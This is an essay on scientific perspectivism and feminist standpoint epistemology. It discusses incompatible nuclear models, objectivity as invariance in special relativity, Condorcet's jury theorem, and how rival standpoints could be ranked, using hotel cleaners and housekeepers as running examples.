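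The philosopher Hasok Chang, by contrast, argued in 2020 that perspectivism must extend to what exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that we can think about nature only through concepts, that there are several conceptual systems, and that there is no neutral way to choose between them. He concludes that claims about what exists are true or false only within a system. We may need concepts to state a truth, as anyone counting the cleaners' injuries needs a definition of "injury", but it does not follow that our concepts make it true.

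Chang's argument is more persuasive when people who use one system cannot express the claims of another. They may then be unable to accept a claim, but this does not make it false for them; they have no view about it.

### Incompatible models

Scientists sometimes use models that contradict each other. Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that perspectivism cannot explain this. Her example was the atomic nucleus, for which physicists have about thirty models. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of ordinary fluid, which obeys classical physics. It predicts some results well, although physicists know that the nucleus obeys quantum mechanics. The shell model treats the nucleus as a quantum object, but its predictions aren't always successful.

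A perspectivist might say the nucleus is classical from one perspective and quantum from another. Morrison replied that the nucleus has a particular structure, so it can't be both. She concluded that physicists can use these models of the nucleus to make predictions but can't accept them as true descriptions. Perspectivism about the nucleus would then be "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism", the view that theories are only useful tools.

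Perspectivists have offered several replies:

- **Relations:** Alexander Rueger suggests that the models describe how a thing behaves in relation to different conditions. This is plausible when the conditions really do differ, as they do for salt. It is harder to see how being a classical object could be a relation of this kind.
- **Integration:** Sandra Mitchell treats each model as accurate but incomplete, and argues that scientists can combine several. This works for the two brain scans, but the nuclear models contradict each other as well as leaving things out.
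- **Possibilities:** Massimi argues that some models tell us what is possible and do not map the actual features of their target. Two models can explore different possibilities without contradiction. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how many models fit this description, or what it means for such a model to represent the actual world.

Morrison seems right that nobody can believe all these models as wholes, but a physicist can accept some parts of a model and reject others. The liquid drop model gives good estimates of the binding energy of many nuclei, and those estimates are just as good for people who prefer the shell model. The claim that the nucleus is a classical drop is false for everyone, including people who find the model useful.

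Making truth relative wouldn't help either. If each model were true only for its users, the models would not conflict, and physicists would have no problem to solve. Physicists do have a problem, because the models make conflicting claims about the same nucleus.

### Moore's argument for a view from nowhere

The philosopher A. W. Moore goes further than Massimi and argues that it is possible to represent the world from no point of view. In *Points of View*, Moore (1997) calls a representation "absolute" if we can combine its content with that of any other "by simple addition". If one person says "I am English" and another says "I am German", we cannot add the two and say "I am English and I am German". We first have to remove the perspective, for instance by naming the speakers. Moore adds that only representations are perspectival, never the facts they represent.

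Anderson's summary of the argument suggests these steps:

1. True representations are true because of how the world is anyway, whatever anyone thinks about it.
2. The world is unified, so a single account could show how it makes all true representations true together.
3. This account would have to cover representations from incompatible perspectives, so it could not belong to any of those perspectives.
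4. Such an account would be absolute, so absolute representations are possible.

In an example from Moore's *The Metaphysics of Perspective*, someone truthfully says "It is humid" on 25 June and "It is snowing" on 25 December. Saying "It is humid and it is snowing" doesn't convey what made both remarks true. A record that gives the dates covers both, but it still isn't absolute, because it depends on a particular calendar.

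Moore's argument depends mostly on the premise that the world is unified. We may always be able to find a wider view that explains how two narrower ones can both be true, but it doesn't follow that there is a widest view. Similarly, for any two whole numbers there is a larger one, but there is no largest whole number. Moore closes this gap by assuming unity, but Anderson points out that Moore gives no further argument for it and that Nietzsche would have rejected it. Fodor likewise thinks that relativists are unlikely to grant that everyone's perspectives are on the same world.

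An absolute representation would also look very different from ordinary research. Moore accepts that referring to a particular thing, such as the Earth, requires a point of view. He suggests conveying that the Earth is 93 million miles from the sun through a general statement about any planet of a certain kind and its star. He does not think that speaking from a point of view makes people wrong, and says we may go on believing that lemons are yellow.

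A claim can hold for everyone without being absolute. People in Riverside can accept the distance from Mountain View to San Francisco in miles without having a representation that is free of all perspectives. They only need to understand the claim well enough to restate or check it. Moore's argument, if it succeeds, shows that such a representation is possible, but defenders of situated knowledge do not need it.

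### Objectivity as invariance

Physicists often have an exact rule for restating one observer's results in another's terms. Nozick built an account of objectivity on such rules in *Invariances* (2001). He proposed that a fact is objective if it is invariant, meaning that it stays the same under all admissible transformations from one description to another.

Special relativity provides a good example. Suppose that a spaceship passes the Earth at 0.6 times the speed of light and later passes a beacon. According to observers on Earth, the two events are 5 years apart in time (t) and 3 light-years apart in space (x). In these units the speed of light, c, is 1. If v is the ship's speed, the crew's figures are:

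t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²) = (5 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 4

x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²) = (3 − 3) / 0.8 = 0

For the crew, the events are 4 years apart and happen in the same place, because the ship is present at both. The two groups disagree about the time and the distance, but they get the same result if they square each and subtract:

- **On Earth:** 5² − 3² = 25 − 9 = 16
- **On the ship:** 4² − 0² = 16 − 0 = 16

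An observer passing the Earth at the same speed in the opposite direction would measure 8.5 years and 7.5 light-years, which also gives 16. The square root of 16 is 4, the number of years that pass on the ship's clock between the two events.

The crew can calculate the figure of 5 years and agree that the events are 5 years apart as measured from Earth, so the figure isn't true only for people on Earth. Khalili, who gives a perspectival reading of special relativity, discusses properties that depend on an observer's frame of reference and properties that don't. Statements about either kind can hold for everyone, but statements about frame-dependent properties have to mention the frame.

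Invariance is a reliable test of objectivity only if the rule for converting between descriptions is correct. Before Einstein, physicists used a rule that made the time between two events the same for all observers, so they would have counted the 5 years as invariant. They needed evidence about the world to discover that the rule was wrong.

Social perspectives have no comparable rule. In this example, the relative velocity is enough to convert measurements made on Earth into the crew's, but no number describes the difference between a manager's position and a cleaner's, and two cleaners at the same hotel may differ just as much. *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* distinguishes the perspectives of individual agents or physical systems from perspectives that consist of aims or conceptual schemes. A social perspective can involve both. According to Anderson, Moore himself concedes that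 people may be unable to understand some concepts without sharing the culture those concepts come from.

Even when both sides use numbers, no fixed ratio converts one side's figure into the other's. Suppose a manager has 25 complaints for every hundred cleaners and wants to calculate how many are hurt. The reporting rates in Kyung and colleagues' review ranged from 9% to 80%. Dividing 25 by 80% gives about 31 hurt cleaners in a hundred, but dividing it by 9% gives about 278, which is impossible. The true number is the same for the manager and the cleaners, but the manager can't calculate it from the complaints.

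## What a standpoint is and what advantage it is said to give

Hotel cleaners know a good deal about their own pain that their manager does not. Standpoint theorists think there are many cases like this. They hold that people with little power are often better placed than the powerful to understand how that power works. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides the theory into three theses:

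1. Knowledge is socially situated. What people are likely to know depends partly on their social location, meaning their place in relations of class, gender, race and the like.
2. Marginalized people, who have little power or status in their society, can have an epistemic advantage on some matters. They are then better placed than others to know about those matters.
3. A standpoint is achieved. It is a critical understanding that people work out from a social location, and nobody has one just by being a woman or a worker.

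The first thesis can be true when the second is false. A hotel's day porter and night porter know different things because of when they work, but neither is necessarily better informed overall. The third thesis matters to defenders because critics often accuse them of crediting every oppressed person with superior insight. In *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, Wylie and Sismondo (2015) found it difficult to identify anyone who holds that view.

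### From the proletariat to the outsider within

The idea goes back to the German philosopher Hegel's account of a master and a slave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Hegel thought the slave becomes self-conscious by struggling against the master and doing work that changes the world. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels applied the idea to workers and the owners of capital.

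The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed the idea of a standpoint in a 1922 essay on working-class consciousness. As Wylie and Sismondo summarize him, he argued that owners see capitalism as natural and just because they created their own position in it. In his view, workers keep running into arbitrary constraints, so they can notice that the official justification doesn't match their lives. This makes them better placed to see that capitalism arose historically and that people could change it.

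Marxists also relied on the special knowledge people have of what they are deliberately doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. If workers come to believe that they must overthrow capitalism together, and act on that belief, they help make it true. But what they know in this way is mainly their own aims. Strikers know they are trying to close a factory, but they can be wrong about whether they will succeed or whether closing it will help them.

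Marx's analysis left out the unpaid work of bearing children, caring for people and cleaning, without which there would be no workers to employ. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, trace feminist standpoint theory to this omission. In 1974 the sociologist Dorothy Smith asked how the everyday world looks to people whose work mostly goes unseen. She thought women's place in the division of labour gave them knowledge that sociologists were ignoring.

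The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock drew the closest parallel with Marx in 1983. Women's labour sustains patriarchy, a social order in which men dominate, just as workers' labour sustains capitalism, and neither system serves the people who do the work. Tanesini, in *Standpoint Then and Now*, finds two arguments here for developing theories that serve women's interests. The first is that such theories would help people change society so that it meets everyone's needs more fairly, which is a reason to want such a theory but not to believe it. The second is that people who don't benefit from a system have less reason to describe it in a self-serving way. This bears on truth, although people who lose from a system can also have an interest in misdescribing it.

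Hartsock also used a psychoanalytic theory according to which boys and girls raised by women develop different styles of thought. This gave many readers the impression that all women share a point of view, and she later largely dropped the theory.

In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced the "outsider within", someone who spends her days among more powerful people without belonging to their group. Her examples included Black women who worked as servants in white households and Black women who became sociologists. As Tanesini explains it, an outsider within has to learn how powerful people think in order to protect herself from them, and she also knows how things look from her own position. Combining the two views gives her a less limited picture than either gives alone. Collins drew on her own working-class Black background to question what sociologists assumed about "the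 family".

Collins's argument requires much less than Lukács's. She only had to show that some people see two sides of an arrangement when others see one, while he had to show that one class understands the whole of society best.

### How the advantage could arise, and how it could fail

The simplest explanation of the advantage is experience. People are more likely to show prejudice when its targets are present, so a club's Black members will probably witness more of its racism than its white members do. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that experience can conflict with a stereotype. A woman who knows that she and her friends are good at mathematics has evidence against the stereotype that women are bad at it. But people often know from experience what happened to them without knowing why. A woman who is turned down for a job may get the same polite letter whether the employer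 avoids hiring women or had a stronger candidate. To find out which, someone has to compare the applications, which the employer's clerk can do but she can't.

Marginalized people may also have a stronger motive to investigate an arrangement that harms them, because they could gain from understanding it. Those who benefit from it may prefer not to know. Tilton cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that white people actively protect their ignorance of racism. But a motive to inquire is not always a motive to find the truth. Cleaners claiming compensation would benefit from a finding that their work caused their pain, whether or not it did. And a worker who can't afford to leave has a reason to keep believing the manager's promise of promotion.

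Collins attributes this advantage to the need to understand both worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori in New Zealand, who had to learn English to survive colonization, while the colonists did not need to learn Māori. The Māori could therefore get some idea of how things looked to the colonists, who were mostly shut out of the Māori world. This advantage can disappear when someone's place among the powerful is insecure. Wylie and Sismondo warn that people who are both insiders and outsiders can be "fierce defenders of the status quo". The first woman to become a partner in a law firm may know how both the secretaries and the partners see the firm. If she depends on the partners' goodwill, she may still insist, and come to believe, that it promotes purely on merit.

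Collective struggle is supposed to turn scattered experiences into a standpoint. In the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement, women compared their experiences, looked for patterns and asked what social arrangements produced them. They could discover that a problem each had thought was private was common, and name it. But people who compare experiences only with others who have the same problem can easily settle on the wrong cause. Suppose ten cleaners with bad backs discover that they all use the same heavy vacuum cleaner, and start a campaign against it. They would also need to talk to cleaners without back pain, because if those cleaners use it too, the vacuum cleaner may have nothing to do with the problem.

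### What a claim of advantage must specify

The claim that "the oppressed know better" is therefore too vague to assess. Elizabeth Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists seven things that a complete standpoint theory must specify. To illustrate them, suppose a housekeeper works full-time for a wealthy couple with children.

| What the theory must specify | The housekeeper's case |
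|---|---|
| Whose location | A person paid to cook and clean in another family's home |
| On what subjects | How much work the house takes, who makes the mess, how the family treats its staff |
| By what feature of the location | The job, which takes her into every room; not her sex or nationality |
| On what ground | She does the work herself and sees the family when there are no guests |
| With what kind of superiority | Greater accuracy and fewer gaps, but not necessarily a better explanation |
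| Over whom | Her employers and their guests, but not another housekeeper in the same house |
| With what access | Anyone who did the job would learn most of it, and her employers could learn some of it by asking |

The couple believe the house takes 30 hours of work a week, because that is what they pay for. The housekeeper knows it takes 37, because she stays until she has finished. If the work grew to 45 hours, she would notice, but the couple would still believe it took 30. Her belief about the hours is therefore sensitive to the facts in a way that theirs is not.

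The couple also believe that their housekeeper is happy and thinks of herself as one of the family. Collins described a stereotype of the Black servant as "faithful and obedient", and Tilton notes that people are sometimes safer acting as such a stereotype leads others to expect. If the couple's power over the housekeeper would lead her to act just as cheerful while looking for another job, her cheerfulness is not evidence that she is content. She can know more than they do about her own contentment without being any cleverer or more honest than they are.

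Her advantage has limits. The couple may hide their debts from her, so she may think they are much richer than they are. Her position also gives her no special knowledge of what housekeepers earn across the country. A statistician who has never worked as a housekeeper could know that better than she or the couple does.

### Differences within groups

Anderson's list also helps with the objection that did most to change standpoint theory. The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman and the writer bell hooks argued that no experience is common to all women, because a woman cannot separate what happens to her as a woman from what happens to her as a person of a certain race, class or sexuality. If they are right, women share no point of view that a theorist could adopt, and a theorist who describes one is probably describing the view of women like herself.

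Collins's Black feminist standpoint avoids the mistake of treating white women as typical, but Tilton and Toole point out that Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the postmodernist conclusion that there is no logical place to stop dividing groups into smaller ones. Eventually each person would have her own standpoint, and "standpoint" would mean no more than "opinion".

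Standpoint theorists have given two main replies. Wylie and Sismondo answer that members of a group need not all have the same experiences, as long as social inequality makes some experiences systematically more common among them. Harding treats the differences as a resource, since people who start from many different lives and work out how those lives are connected will learn more than people who start from one.

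Both replies are reasonable, but neither settles how large a group a theorist may speak about. That depends on which feature of a location produces the knowledge. The housekeeper goes home every evening, while another might live in her employers' house and lose her visa if they dismissed her. Both know how long it takes to clean a kitchen because they clean one, whatever their nationality. Only the live-in housekeeper knows from experience what it is like to be on call at night and afraid to refuse. A theorist can treat them as one group when writing about cleaning but must separate them when writing about being on call. She has no reason to divide a group further once its members share the relevant feature.

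Modest claims are easier to defend this way than ambitious ones. Hartsock assumed that all women share a significant number of interests, which Tanesini calls "at least debatable".

### Advantage from a location and privilege from a standpoint

The housekeeper learned how long her work takes without having to study or campaign. Toole calls this kind of gain epistemic *advantage* and reserves epistemic *privilege* for what people gain by achieving a standpoint. The housekeeper might achieve one by meeting other domestic workers, finding that they all work unpaid hours, and asking why employers regard those hours as a kindness between friends.

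Toole defines advantage by adapting an example from philosophers who study disagreement. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic and have both seen the bill, each is as likely to be right. If one of them has drunk too much wine, or only guessed at the total, the other is more likely to be right. Toole concludes that a person has an advantage on a question if she has more of the relevant evidence or is better at reasoning from it.

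Because Toole's definition requires only one of its two conditions, two people can each have an advantage over the other. If one friend has seen the bill but is drunk, and the other is sober but has only guessed, each has an advantage by this definition, but they can't both be more likely to be right. The conditions therefore establish who is better placed only when other things are equal, and other things often aren't equal between marginalized and privileged people.

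The philosopher Uma Narayan pointed out in 1988 that oppression also deprives people of education, free time and information. People may be poor partly because nobody taught them to read the laws that keep them poor. Lidal Dror, a recent critic, argues that social scientists and historians are best placed to understand marginalization because they can do systematic research.

Tanesini offers two replies. The first is that a standpoint is a body of claims, not a kind of person. The thesis would then be that theories which serve the interests of oppressed people are more accurate than theories which serve the powerful, whoever works them out. This removes the difficulty about schooling, but it means giving up the claim that oppressed people themselves know better, and Tanesini accepts that it is an open question whether such theories are more accurate. The second reply is that powerful people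 face a worse obstacle than lack of schooling, because they have selfish reasons not to know. That may be so, but nobody has shown how to compare the two obstacles in general.

It is better to compare them one question at a time. Lack of schooling hardly affects what the housekeeper knows about her hours, but it matters a great deal for explaining why housekeepers' wages are low, which requires knowing about labour law, migration and other employers. A historian may be well equipped to explain the low wages, but would have little to work with if no housekeeper had ever told anyone about the unpaid hours.

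Toole's account of privilege relies on a comparison with professional training. Medical training lets a doctor infer high blood pressure from symptoms that the patient takes for panic attacks. Toole argues that consciousness-raising similarly gives people concepts that help them notice things and draw better conclusions. Someone with the concept of colorism (prejudice in favour of lighter skin) may notice that magazines put light-skinned Black actresses on their covers more often than dark-skinned ones.

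The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a doctor can also find out that a diagnosis was wrong by measuring the patient's blood pressure. Anyone who suspects colorism can likewise count the covers. Without such a check, training may only make people more confident, as it did for phrenologists, who learned to read character from the bumps on a skull. Toole says that consciousness-raising is necessary and sufficient for epistemic privilege. The case of the cleaners who blamed the vacuum cleaner suggests that it isn't sufficient, unless we say that people haven't really raised their consciousness until they get the right answer. We would then need to know the answer before we could tell who was privileged.

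### Achievement or a majority vote

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has a related worry about who decides that someone has achieved a standpoint. If academics decide, they may recognize only people who agree with them, and so exclude people whose views they meant to learn. Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, therefore drops the achievement thesis. On his account, a marginalized group's standpoint on a question is the view that would win a majority vote among the members whom the question affects. Inspired by the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, he argues that others should often defer to this majority.

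Bright's case draws on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the 18th century. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. For three voters, the probability that the majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If *p* is 0.6, the total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the majority does slightly better than a single voter. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A large group can therefore be very reliable even if its members have no special training and are only slightly better than chance.

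The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even less reliable than a single voter. If *p* is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently. If 100 of the voters copy the remaining one, the group is no more reliable than that one person. Bright holds that real situations of oppression often meet the conditions for group accuracy.

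Milanovich, who defended the achievement thesis in 2025, objects that marginalized people grow up with the same misinformation and prejudice as everyone else, and may believe false things about themselves or other groups. A leader who only represents the majority's view would have no basis for challenging it. In terms of the theorem, a widespread ideology can push *p* below one half and lead people to make similar errors. Milanovich thinks a standpoint should be an analysis of how a group came to believe what it does, so that its members can examine those beliefs.

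Milanovich illustrates the difference with Toole's example of a student in a wheelchair who knows that her college has too few automatic doors. She learned this by trying to get to class, and it is all the college needs from her to fix its doors. She would begin to develop a standpoint by asking, for instance, why the college treats access as her problem, or whether other groups of students face related barriers.

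Bright and Milanovich are partly answering different questions. A vote is a good way to find out what housekeepers think about their hours, and probably also how long those hours are. It is a weaker guide to the causes of their low pay, because many of them may have heard the same wrong explanation. But Milanovich's account does not resolve Bright's worry, since someone still has to judge whether an analysis is critical enough. Letting the majority of the group reject the analysis would offer some protection against scholars who mistake their own opinions for the group's standpoint.

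### Whether powerful people can reach a standpoint

If a standpoint takes work, it may be open to anyone who does the work. Some standpoint theorists deny this. Sharon Crasnow, for example, wrote in 2008 that a marginalized location is necessary for epistemic privilege, though not sufficient. Tilton argues that this view leads to an unacceptable conclusion:

1. Only people in a marginalized position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
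2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.
3. Therefore, socially dominant people face strong limits on what they can know about the oppression of others.

The argument is valid, and Tilton rejects its conclusion by rejecting the first premise. She compares two white American feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published an influential book on rape as a means of controlling women. The activist and philosopher Angela Davis criticized it for relying on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. The historian Gerda Lerner had already attacked that myth in 1972 and explained how it was linked to the myth that Black women are promiscuous. Since Lerner was also white, being white did not make Brownmiller's mistake inevitable.

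One case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and there is a second in the theory's own history, since Tanesini notes that Marx was not a member of the working class. Neither case shows that such understanding is common or easy. Lerner also wrote that Black women had seen the connection "very clearly" and had been early leaders in the fight against lynching. Lerner could reach the standpoint partly because they had reached it first. This fits Tilton's view that marginalized people have the evidence and incentives needed to create a standpoint, which others can then come to share to varying degrees.

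Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, reply that some of this knowledge is emotional and that only people who have lived through the oppression can have it. They take an example from the philosopher Peter Goldie. A person may know from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. After she slips and hears the ice crack, she thinks of the danger with fear, and in Goldie's view what she thinks has changed as well as how she feels.

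Walter and Mossner criticize Dror's thought experiment about Jane, a white activist who knows everything about American racism that one can learn without being Black. Dror grants that Jane doesn't know how it feels to suffer racism, but denies that this puts her at a disadvantage in understanding how racism works. Walter and Mossner reply with the example of sexual harassment. No list of outward behaviour covers all cases, because the same remark can be friendly on one occasion and threatening on another. A man who has learned from women's reports that groping and catcalling are harassment will still be unsure whether a comment on a colleague's smile is too, while a woman who has often been harassed may recognize at once whether it is.

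They also cite the writer Julia Serano, who knew before her gender transition that men harassed women. She had assumed the men were crudely expressing sexual interest, but changed her mind when they began to direct their rage at her. This is better evidence than the ice example, because Serano revised her explanation of other people's behaviour as well as learning what harassment felt like.

These examples make it plausible that lived experience improves people's judgement of new cases, but it is harder to see why nobody else could judge them the same way. Serano put what she had learned into words, and a reader who had shared her old assumption can now give it up. Walter and Mossner reply that such a reader would be stuck if marginalized people stopped explaining, because he can't have the experience himself. That is true, but a historian is also stuck when witnesses refuse to talk, and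 we don't conclude that historians can't know what witnesses tell them. Perhaps nobody can know exactly how harassment feels without having suffered it. But other people can find out whether it has happened and how often, even if they are slower and make more mistakes.

### Whether to defer

People often cite standpoint theory as a reason to defer to marginalized people, accepting their judgement as one's own. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò opposes such deference. He describes a journalist who offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò, a professor, objects that the marginalized people whom journalists and academics meet are usually the most advantaged members of their groups. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) summarizes his argument that deference also turns marginalized people into caricatures and weakens relationships between people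 working for the same ends.

Tilton and Toole agree that standpoint theory doesn't support general deference to marginalized people. They distinguish two reasons for deferring. One is lack of time, which is why we accept climate scientists' conclusions even though we could in principle reach them ourselves. The other is that we could never learn the truth ourselves, and Tilton and Toole deny that this is the case with oppression. They recommend giving marginalized people's testimony extra weight on relevant subjects, asking for their reasons and including them in the inquiry. They argue that someone who merely accepts a verdict can't explain it to others or recognize a similar wrong the next time.

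Toole's comparison with experts makes Tilton and Toole's objection to deference harder to maintain. We normally defer to doctors without learning medicine, and if consciousness-raising resembles medical training, a busy person seems entitled to defer to those who have done it. The objection is strongest against habitual deference, and against people who defer to avoid learning about matters they are partly responsible for.

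Bright's proposal addresses a different part of the problem. Táíwò objects that people defer to whoever happens to be in the room, and a majority of the whole group is much less likely than the people in the room to consist of the group's most advantaged members. Suppose the only cleaner on a hotel's safety committee says the new mattresses are hurting people's backs. She may well be right, and the manager has good reason to look into the mattresses. But the cleaner was able to join the committee because she works days and speaks fluent English, and the manager still hasn't heard from the night shift.

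## How rival standpoints could be ranked

A hotel's manager and its cleaners may disagree about why the cleaners get hurt, and each side can explain why the other is badly placed to judge. The cleaners say that the manager never lifts a mattress and doesn't want to pay for lighter ones. The manager says that the cleaners want compensation and see only their own floors. Standpoint theorists would normally favour the cleaners on this subject. They answer critics who accuse them of relativism by saying that some standpoints are better than others. But someone has to justify this ranking, and that person also has a standpoint.

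Cormick (2022), in *Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?*, considers where the justification could come from. Each possible source causes trouble:

1. The ranking may depend on a standpoint, as every other claim does on this theory. Then nobody can rank standpoints neutrally, and standpoint theory is a form of relativism.
2. The favoured standpoint may vouch for itself. Then the argument is circular.
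3. People may be able to rank standpoints without relying on any of them. Then it seems that they could have learned about society in the same way, and standpoints are unnecessary.

Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, argues that standpoint theorists should accept relativism, which most of them would rather avoid. In 1993 the philosopher Helen Longino described a circularity in ranking standpoints. We need a theory of society to tell which social position gives the best view of it, but if only people with the right standpoint can work out such a theory, we must already know which standpoint is right. Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist whom Cormick quotes, had complained in 1982 that in Marxism the proletarian point of view "is its own judge". Saint-Croix (2018) points out in *Non-Ideal Epistemology in a Social World* that owners could defend their standpoint with an equally circular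 argument.

A circular argument also gives nobody a reason to change sides. The Polish philosopher Adam Schaff told students of society to "consciously adopt class and party positions" that suited the interests of the proletariat. A student who asks why needs a reason she can appreciate before she follows the advice.

Parekh also argued that Marx must already have known what capitalism was like to conclude that only workers could see it clearly. But in that case Marx had learned about capitalism without the workers' point of view, so he didn't need their point of view to understand it.

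### Exempting the ranking

One way to escape would be to say that claims about society depend on a standpoint, with an exception for claims about standpoints themselves. Cormick finds a similar position in the work of the Marxist sociologist Michael Löwy. Löwy held that social scientists can't settle their disagreements on neutral ground, because none of them can leave their class viewpoint behind. He still ranked the workers' view above the owners', arguing that workers need the truth while owners benefit from illusions.

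This exception looks ad hoc. If class interests affect how people weigh evidence about wages or strikes, they presumably also affect how people weigh the argument that workers need the truth. Löwy gives no reason to think otherwise. His argument also relies on the claim that workers are oppressed. A defender of capitalism may reply that private property makes everyone richer, workers included. Löwy could answer with economic evidence only if people could assess such evidence neutrally, which he denies.

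### Checking a standpoint like a clock

Suppose someone has an old clock and wants to know whether it keeps good time. She compares it with the church bells, which ring only by day. If the two agree from morning to evening, she can rely on the clock at night. She needed another way of telling the time to check the clock, but she still needs the clock when the bells are silent.

Cormick uses the comparison with a clock to show how a ranking could avoid being circular without making standpoints unnecessary. People can judge a standpoint by how well research from it has done on questions they can settle without it, then let the more successful standpoint guide research on questions they can't yet settle. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had similarly proposed in 1994 that standpoints be compared as "more or less reliable ways of generating true beliefs".

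Michaelian's *Privileged Standpoints/Reliable Processes* (2008) develops Kitcher's suggestion by treating a standpoint as a process for forming beliefs. Researchers who follow it let the lives of a marginalized group determine which questions they ask and which they treat as urgent. Anyone can follow it, and people who don't can check its results. Like Elizabeth Anderson, Michaelian requires anyone who calls one standpoint better than another to say on which topics it is better.

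This proposal has a gap, because choosing a question doesn't produce an answer. Two teams might both start from the cleaners' complaint about mattresses, but if one runs a trial and the other takes a vote, they will probably differ in reliability. A record of successes is therefore evidence about a whole approach, including its methods. Isolating what the standpoint contributes would require comparing teams that use the same methods but start from different people's lives.

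Cormick makes a more modest claim than Michaelian. On his account, the record justifies decisions about how to do research, such as whom to include in a team, but researchers still assess the findings on shared grounds. Even then, managers who only asked the cleaners an occasional question would often miss what the cleaners know, and Saint-Croix explains why. A driver who doesn't realize that soft brakes are a problem won't take the car to a mechanic, and managers may likewise fail to recognize when they need to ask.

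### A record of twenty questions

Suppose two teams study injuries at a chain of hotels, one starting from what cleaners say and the other from what managers say. Over several years, both teams predict the answers to the same 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a new trolley will reduce wrist pain. Trials later answer all 20, and show that the team that started from what cleaners say was right on 18 and the other team on 12.

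The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for turning such a record into an estimate. If a method has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the probability that it will succeed next time is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This gives 19/22, or about 86%, for the cleaners' team and 13/22, or about 59%, for the managers'. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first question. It is cautious about short records, so that one success in one attempt gives 2/3 and not certainty. It also assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and the totals may conceal differences of kind:

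| Questions | Cleaners' team | Managers' team |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 18 right (estimate 86%) | 12 right (estimate 59%) |
| 15 about equipment | 15 right (94%) | 9 right (59%) |
| 5 about work schedules | 3 right (57%) | 3 right (57%) |
| 14 whose verdicts both sides accept | 12 right (81%) | 12 right (81%) |

The cleaners' team leads only because it did better on questions about equipment. The record is therefore no reason to prefer either team in a dispute about schedules, and pay is even further from what the trials covered. Researchers also tend to settle the questions that are easy to measure, so the settled questions are a poor sample of those that remain.

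It would help to know why the cleaners' team did well. Michaelian borrows Harding's example of a stick in a pond, which looks bent from one place and straight from another. Optics explains why the stick looks bent, and anyone who understands the explanation can predict where else the illusion will occur. If the cleaners' team succeeded because cleaners handle the equipment every day, we can expect it to do well with next year's equipment, but we have no such reason to trust it on what other hotels pay.

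A high score isn't enough to show that a team's answers depend on the facts, either. If the right answer to 18 of the questions was yes, a team that always said yes would also score 18. One would have to look at how the cleaners' team did on the questions where the right answer was no.

The managers may also dispute what counts as settled. In the last row of the table, they reject the verdicts on six questions about equipment, all of which their team got wrong, and this makes the two records equal. They may simply dislike the results, and it would be harder for them to object if both sides had agreed on the trials beforehand. But they might have a good objection, for example that the cleaners knew which trolley was new and expected it to help.

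Cormick replies that nobody can assess a standpoint without taking some knowledge for granted. The philosopher José Medina, for instance, assumes that racism exists when he cites an experiment with mock juries as evidence that racially mixed groups are more alert to it. People who refuse to assume anything of this kind can't give others a reason to adopt any standpoint. Cormick is right, but his method therefore can't help when the two sides share too little to agree on a test.

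### The experimenter's regress

Physicists met both problems when they first looked for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he was detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Collins used this dispute to illustrate a circle he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find the right result, but they needed to know the right result to tell whether a detector was good. Rival standpoints are in the same position if only people with a good standpoint can tell which results are right.

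The calibration Franklin had in mind meant sending pulses of known energy into the bars and checking whether the instruments registered them. The critics' method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method might suit better. This is the same worry as doubting that success with trolleys carries over to pay. The critics then analysed their own data with both methods and found no waves with either.

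Weber had also reported signals that reached his detector and a colleague's at the same moment. Because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings he compared were made about four hours apart. His method had produced a positive result when there was no common signal.

Most physicists had rejected Weber's claims by the late 1970s, but they still had no confirmed gravitational wave to test a detector on. In 2010, as a test, a few scientists at the LIGO observatory secretly added an artificial signal to its data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning that it was artificial. LIGO detected a real wave in September 2015, when its instruments in Louisiana and Washington State recorded matching signals about seven milliseconds apart. In August 2017, LIGO and its Italian counterpart, Virgo, detected waves from two colliding neutron stars. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays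 about two seconds later, and astronomers found the afterglow in the part of the sky that the detectors had indicated.

The 2017 collision let physicists check their detectors against an event that other instruments had also observed, so their reasoning was no longer circular. Modern detectors are also far more sensitive than Weber's and have found nothing like the frequent, strong signals he reported. This doesn't refute Collins's account of what persuaded physicists in the 1970s, since they decided some forty years before this check was possible. But it shows that such a regress need not be permanent. In this case, at least, the physicists who relied on imperfect calibration before then reached the right conclusion about Weber.

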